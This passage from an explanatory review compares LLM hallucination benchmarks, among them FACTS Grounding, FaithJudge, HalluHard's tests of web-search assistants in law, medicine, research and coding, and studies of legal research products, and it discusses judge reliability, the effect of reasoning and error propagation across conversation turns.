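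Failure rates vary widely by task. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on one of 139 questions but on a quarter of the FaithBench summaries. Llama-3.1-8B failed on half of the business descriptions, although it did only moderately worse than GPT-4o on RAGTruth summaries.

These rates are probably higher than a user would see with ordinary documents. FaithBench uses articles that had proved difficult for automatic checkers, and Tamber and colleagues removed any *RAGTruth* source on which none of the six original models had hallucinated. They also counted invalid replies, such as a failure to summarize the article meaningfully, as hallucination, so their percentages, like those from FACTS Grounding, don't measure only unsupported content.

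Even with annotated examples, judges disagreed widely about how many replies were bad. Of o3-mini's 511 replies, o3-mini itself flagged 64, Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged 29 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 94, so the measured failure rate ranged from 6% to 18%. But all three judges ranked Llama 4 Maverick last, and they differed only on whether Gemini 2.0 Flash or o3-mini came first. The ranking of models with very different failure rates is therefore more trustworthy than the percentage for any one model.

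### Do reasoning models add more unsupported content?

A common claim about these leaderboards is that reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps before they reply, are less faithful to documents. OpenAI's results on FACTS Grounding seem to support it. In December 2024, o1-preview scored 61.7 and o1-mini 62.0, while the non-reasoning GPT-4o scored 78.8. Replies that failed to answer the request don't explain the gap, since removing them lowered the o1 models' scores by half a point or less. In December 2025, o3 and o4-mini had the two lowest scores, below GPT-4.1, which is also a non-reasoning model.

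But two of the top three models in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, are also reasoning models. This would be hard to explain if reasoning in general made models unfaithful.

FaithJudge's results don't support the claim either. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) gives later results for selected models. The three with the lowest failure rates were all reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash (6.3%), Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7%) and DeepSeek's R1-0528 (9.8%). Among OpenAI's models, reasoning made little visible difference. o3-mini failed on 12.5% of replies, compared with 11.9% for GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o. Since o3-mini was also the judge, its figure may be too low.

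Results on the two benchmarks may differ partly because FACTS Grounding asks for long replies, and a reply fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. A reasoning model that writes more, or draws more conclusions from the document, has more chances to make such a claim. Reasoning could also help if the model uses it to check a draft against the document. Some of OpenAI's reasoning models did badly on long replies, but these results don't show that reasoning was the cause, because o1-preview and GPT-4o differ in more than whether they reason, and so do o3 and GPT-4.1. A fair test would give the same model the same documents with reasoning switched on and off.

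## Assistants with web search in law, medicine, research and coding

FACTS Grounding and Vectara's leaderboard supply the document the model should answer from. An assistant with web search must find its own sources, as the early search-equipped chatbots did, and often cites them so that users can check its claims. *HalluHard*, which Dongyang Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests such assistants in three-turn conversations. Outside coding, it counts a claim as a hallucination if the citation is wrong or the cited source does not support the claim. The best assistant tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average hallucination rate of 30% with web search and 60% without it.

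### Questions, follow-ups and citations

The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on coding. In one legal question, a mechanic is on trial for assault, and a witness would testify that the mechanic said the night before the crime that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. The question is whether the court should admit this testimony. GPT-5-mini wrote the medical questions from published guidelines and the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of these papers have between 5 and 30 citations and half have more than 1,000. The coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir.

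A second language model plays the user. It reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up question, then writes another after the next reply. Outside coding, software adds an instruction to every question to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit costs, the researchers used only 100 of the opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, but all 200 in coding.

In the three fields with citations, an automatic judge built on GPT-5-mini checks up to five randomly chosen claims per reply.

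1. It extracts claims that come with a citation.
2. It searches the web for evidence in up to five rounds and downloads the full text of the most promising sources, including PDFs.
3. It selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the cited source exists and matches the citation, and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as hallucinated.

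This test measures whether the assistant's statements are faithful to the sources it cites. The judge doesn't see which pages the assistant read, so the test can't show whether the assistant kept to its search results. A true statement counts as hallucinated if the cited source doesn't contain it, and the judge never checks statements without citations.

The judge checks coding replies differently because programmers seldom cite sources. It reads the whole reply and looks for installation commands, imports and function calls that refer to things that don't exist. For example, pandas is a real Python library for handling data, but it has no function called "read_jsonl". A reply with even one such error counts as hallucinated.

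### Rates with and without search

The researchers tested two models with and without search. They left out Gemini with search because the judge could not open the links it returned, and open-weight models because their developers' interfaces had no built-in search. The table gives hallucination rates for Claude Opus 4.5 and for GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on.

| Field | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search |
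|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average rate for Opus and cut it by 29% for GPT-5.2. The largest improvements were in research and medicine, where both models did very badly without search. The paper's introduction gives an average rate of about 30% for both models with search, but its results table gives 38.2% for GPT-5.2.

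GPT-5.2's rate in law and Opus's rate in coding were slightly higher with search, but both increases could be due to chance. GPT-5.2's rate rose by 2 points, while another model's rate in law varied between 64.6% and 69.4% when the researchers changed only the randomness of its word choice. The paper does not report how often each model searched, and Opus may have searched less when writing code.

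The averages combine error rates per reply, used for coding, with error rates per claim, used for the other fields. If each claim had a 30% chance of being wrong and errors were independent, about 83% of replies would have at least one error among the five claims checked. Opus's 29.0% per reply in coding is therefore a much better result than its 29.2% per claim in medicine.

The legal rates in *HalluHard* are also far higher than the 1.5% of GPT-5's claims about the EU's data protection law that Das and colleagues found to be hallucinated. Much of the gap probably comes from the difference in task. Das and colleagues' system had one body of law to search, and they checked each claim against the evidence, while the assistants in *HalluHard* had the whole web to search and were told to give exact page references to court cases.

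All of these models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. Rates were already falling quickly. Without search or reasoning, the average fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 58.8% for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months later.

### Wrong citations and unsupported claims

An assistant may cite a source that does not exist or differs from its description, or it may misstate what a real source says. The second error is harder to notice because a user who looks up the source will find it. In one case, an assistant cited a real trademark ruling about the name "Fish-Fri", a phonetic spelling that the court treated as describing the product. The assistant claimed that the ruling contained a general rule about puns and double meanings, but a human checker found no such rule in it.

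The paper reports the two failure rates separately for research questions, but they overlap. The judge is instructed to mark content as unsupported when its citation fails, because there is no verified source to compare it with. Subtracting the share of claims with wrong citations from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Research questions | Wrong citation | Correct citation, unsupported claim | Correct citation, supported claim |
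|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2, search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed roughly four fifths of the wrong citations for both GPT-5.2 and Opus, but it was less effective against unsupported claims. The share of GPT-5.2's claims that misreported a real source hardly changed. This understates the improvement in content, because more of the model's citations were now correct. Among claims with a correct citation, the share that the source failed to support fell from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

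The researchers suggest that this problem is especially severe in research because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. An assistant can confirm a paper's title and authors and read its abstract, but it has to guess at the details. Titles also appear in many places online, while a paper's details usually appear only in the paper itself. The same explanation may apply to code, where invented function calls were more common than invented packages.

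Opus's lower rate may also be partly due to the sources it chose. It cited encyclopaedia pages far more often than GPT-5.2, which found more research papers. Encyclopaedia pages are easier for both the assistant and the judge to read. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Opus would describe a given paper more accurately than GPT-5.2.

The wrong-citation rates overstate how often models invent sources. The judge rejects a citation if any stated detail is wrong, and in one case it rejected a real physics education article because the page range ended at 644 instead of 645. The instruction to cite also makes the test unusually hard without search, since the model must recall authors, dates and page numbers from its weights. Some of the benefit of search is therefore more accurate references to sources the model could already identify.

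### The judge's mistakes

Checking citations by hand is slow. Two postgraduate students took about 10 hours to check roughly 120 claims from 10 research replies, because they had to understand each paper first. They agreed on 93.5% of citations and 92.5% of content decisions. The automatic judge matched their shared verdict on 97.0% of citations and 87.9% of content decisions. An older method that uses only short search excerpts matched it on 81.8% of content decisions, so fetching the full text appears to help.

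In law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's decisions and agreed with 94% of them on citations and 86% on content. The reviewer was checking verdicts the judge had already given, which may have made agreement more likely. The paper reports no human check of the judge in medicine or coding.

The judge wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others. It accepted the claim about puns in the "Fish-Fri" ruling but rejected a real appeals court decision because it could not confirm the volume and page numbers. In the research domain, it rejected a claim about the psychologist Carol Dweck's book on motivation because the assistant had added sample questions for a physics class. The human checkers considered the claim supported, and so did another automatic judge, which treated the questions as illustrations of Dweck's advice.

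Disagreement on 12% to 14% of content decisions is too small to explain the 54-point drop in Opus's rate on research questions. It could matter for smaller differences, such as the 3-point gap between the two models in law with search. It also makes the exact rates uncertain. If most of the mistakes were false alarms, a measured rate of 30% could correspond to a true rate below 20%.

### Legal research products

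The researchers took 200 legal questions from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study of products that lawyers pay for. In 2024, Magesh's team put about 200 questions to GPT-4 without retrieval and to three products that search their companies' legal databases before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

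A reply counted as hallucinated if it made a false statement about the law or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. This happened in about 17% of replies from Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, 33% from Westlaw and 43% from GPT-4. With about 200 questions, the gap between Westlaw and GPT-4 is only about two standard errors, but the other two products clearly hallucinated less often than GPT-4.

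LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" legal citations. If that means only that the cited cases exist, a product could keep that promise and still misstate what a court decided. *HalluHard* found that, on research questions, 94% of the claims GPT-5.2 made with search had a correct citation, but the source supported only 47% of the claims.

Magesh and colleagues compared finished products with a general model, so the differences in their rates may come from the underlying models, the databases or the instructions as well as from retrieval. *HalluHard* isolates the effect of search better because it tests the same model with and without search. The two sets of legal rates can't be used to judge whether assistants have improved since 2024, because one study counted replies and the other counted claims, and because a general assistant that searches the web lacks the products' databases.

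### A conversation in three turns

HalluHard's website, *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard*, illustrates the test with a short conversation about hallucination. The user first asks what it means for language models to hallucinate. The assistant explains that a model can make a confident, fluent statement that reliable evidence does not support, and cites a 2023 paper by Ji and others.

The user then asks for a straightforward test of hallucination. The assistant recommends SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and cites "Wei et al., 2024". It describes the questions as difficult, varied and partly about time-sensitive knowledge. The judge finds the paper and confirms the citation, but the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time, which contradicts part of the claim. The judge marks the whole claim as hallucinated, although most of it is right.

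In the third turn, the user objects that SimpleQA is rather simple and asks about longer, open-ended replies. The assistant suggests LongFact, which it says splits a reply into separate facts and measures how many a web search supports. It cites "Wei et al., 2024", as it did for SimpleQA, but the two papers are by different Weis. A reader who had just looked up the SimpleQA paper could easily return to it by mistake. In their comparison with human checkers, the researchers found that citations with only an author and a year caused much of the disagreement about whether a source was correctly identified.

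The third reply does not repeat the mistake about time-sensitive questions, but the mistake is still in the conversation. If the user had next asked whether SimpleQA could test a model's knowledge of this year's elections, the assistant's context would have included its own false description.

### Why later replies can be worse

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversations went on. The researchers attribute this to errors carried forward. Each new reply depends on the whole conversation, including the assistant's earlier mistakes, and nothing in the input marks them as wrong.

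The direct evidence comes from wrong citations in the first reply to a research question that appeared again later. These models had no search.

| Model | Wrong citations in the first reply | Repeated later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 (20%) |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 (13%) |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 223 | 21 (9%) |
| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (4%) |

Errors can carry forward, but most wrong citations never reappeared, so repeated citations may explain only part of the rise. An error can also spread even if the wrong citation isn't repeated. If the first reply misstates a ruling, the simulated user may ask about the misstated rule, and the assistant then has to answer a question with a false premise.

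Another possible cause is that the follow-up questions are harder. In law, the simulated user has instructions to ask about specific precedents, cases or principles, so a conversation may move from well-known rules to obscure details. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from errors carried over from earlier replies. Researchers could test this by correcting the first reply, asking the same follow-up question, and checking whether the second reply improves.

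A smaller experiment in *HalluHard* found that models were more likely to guess when asked about obscure real works than about invented ones, which they more often declined to answer questions about. The experiment used 350 short questions about artworks and papers. One asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar, and another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", which does not exist. The researchers suggest that an obscure real work leaves enough trace in a model's training data to seem familiar, but not enough to supply the details.

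Coding conversations showed the opposite trend, with fewer errors in later turns. They often began with a broad request to build something and then narrowed to fixing one function or handling one special case. A narrower task gives the model fewer chances to call functions that don't exist. So the number of turns alone doesn't determine whether a conversation becomes less reliable.

### The effect of reasoning

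*HalluHard* also compares the same model with reasoning switched on and off, which the document leaderboards did not do. Without search, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 71.8% to 64.8% for GPT-5 and from 58.8% to 53.8% for GPT-5.2. However, GPT-5.2's rate rose with reasoning in medicine, from 72.7% to 74.0%, and in Python, from 22.7% to 30.0%. DeepSeek's reasoning version had about the same rate (76.8%) as its non-reasoning version (75.8%).

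More reasoning did not steadily reduce errors either. In law, GPT-5.2's error rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. The number of distinct sources it cited increased with effort, from 647 with no reasoning to 920 with high effort. The judge checked at most five claims per reply, so these rates exclude any further errors in longer replies.

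These results make it less likely that reasoning generally increases unsupported content. But the models were not given search results or other documents, so the comparison does not show whether reasoning makes a model more or less faithful to supplied text.

### Detecting errors in conversations with retrieved passages

Search is harder in a conversation because follow-up questions depend on earlier ones. A customer who has been discussing mortgages might ask, "And for a second home?" Those words don't mention mortgages, so the system has to rewrite them as a complete question before searching.

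Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *K-FinHallu*, avoided this problem to study whether models can detect unsupported content in such conversations. They built conversations of four to eight turns from Korean financial documents and used a complete version of each question to find ten passages. GPT-4o wrote replies supported by the gold passage. Language models then inserted one error into each conversation, and people reviewed the results.

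The planted errors included wrong numbers, misunderstood financial terms, invented details and contradictions of something the assistant had said earlier. From the fourth turn on, some questions asked the assistant to confirm a previous statement, so the detector had to check the conversation as well as the passages. In other cases, the researchers kept the original reply but replaced all the passages with similar ones that lacked the answer. The reply might still be true, but with the new passages the assistant should have abstained. Cho and colleagues also counted an unnecessary refusal as a hallucination, although a refusal adds no unsupported content.

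Half of the 808 test cases contained an error, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Llama-3.3-70B was right 72.2% of the time. Qwen3-8B did almost as well, at 72.0%, but caught only 53.3% of the errors. Llama-3.1-8B caught 95.8% of them but also flagged about 88% of the error-free cases, so it was right only 53.7% of the time.

Cho and colleagues then fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights on similar conversations and explanations of the errors. It detected errors about as well as leading commercial models, or better. All the models were still weakest at judging whether a refusal was justified. As with the detector trained on HaluEval, the training and test errors were created in the same way, so the model may do less well on mistakes that an assistant makes naturally.

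This model checks replies but does not write them. Neither *HalluHard* nor the study of legal products compared an assistant fine-tuned for the task with a prompted version of the same model. None of the three studies shows whether such fine-tuning would reduce the errors that remain when an assistant can search.
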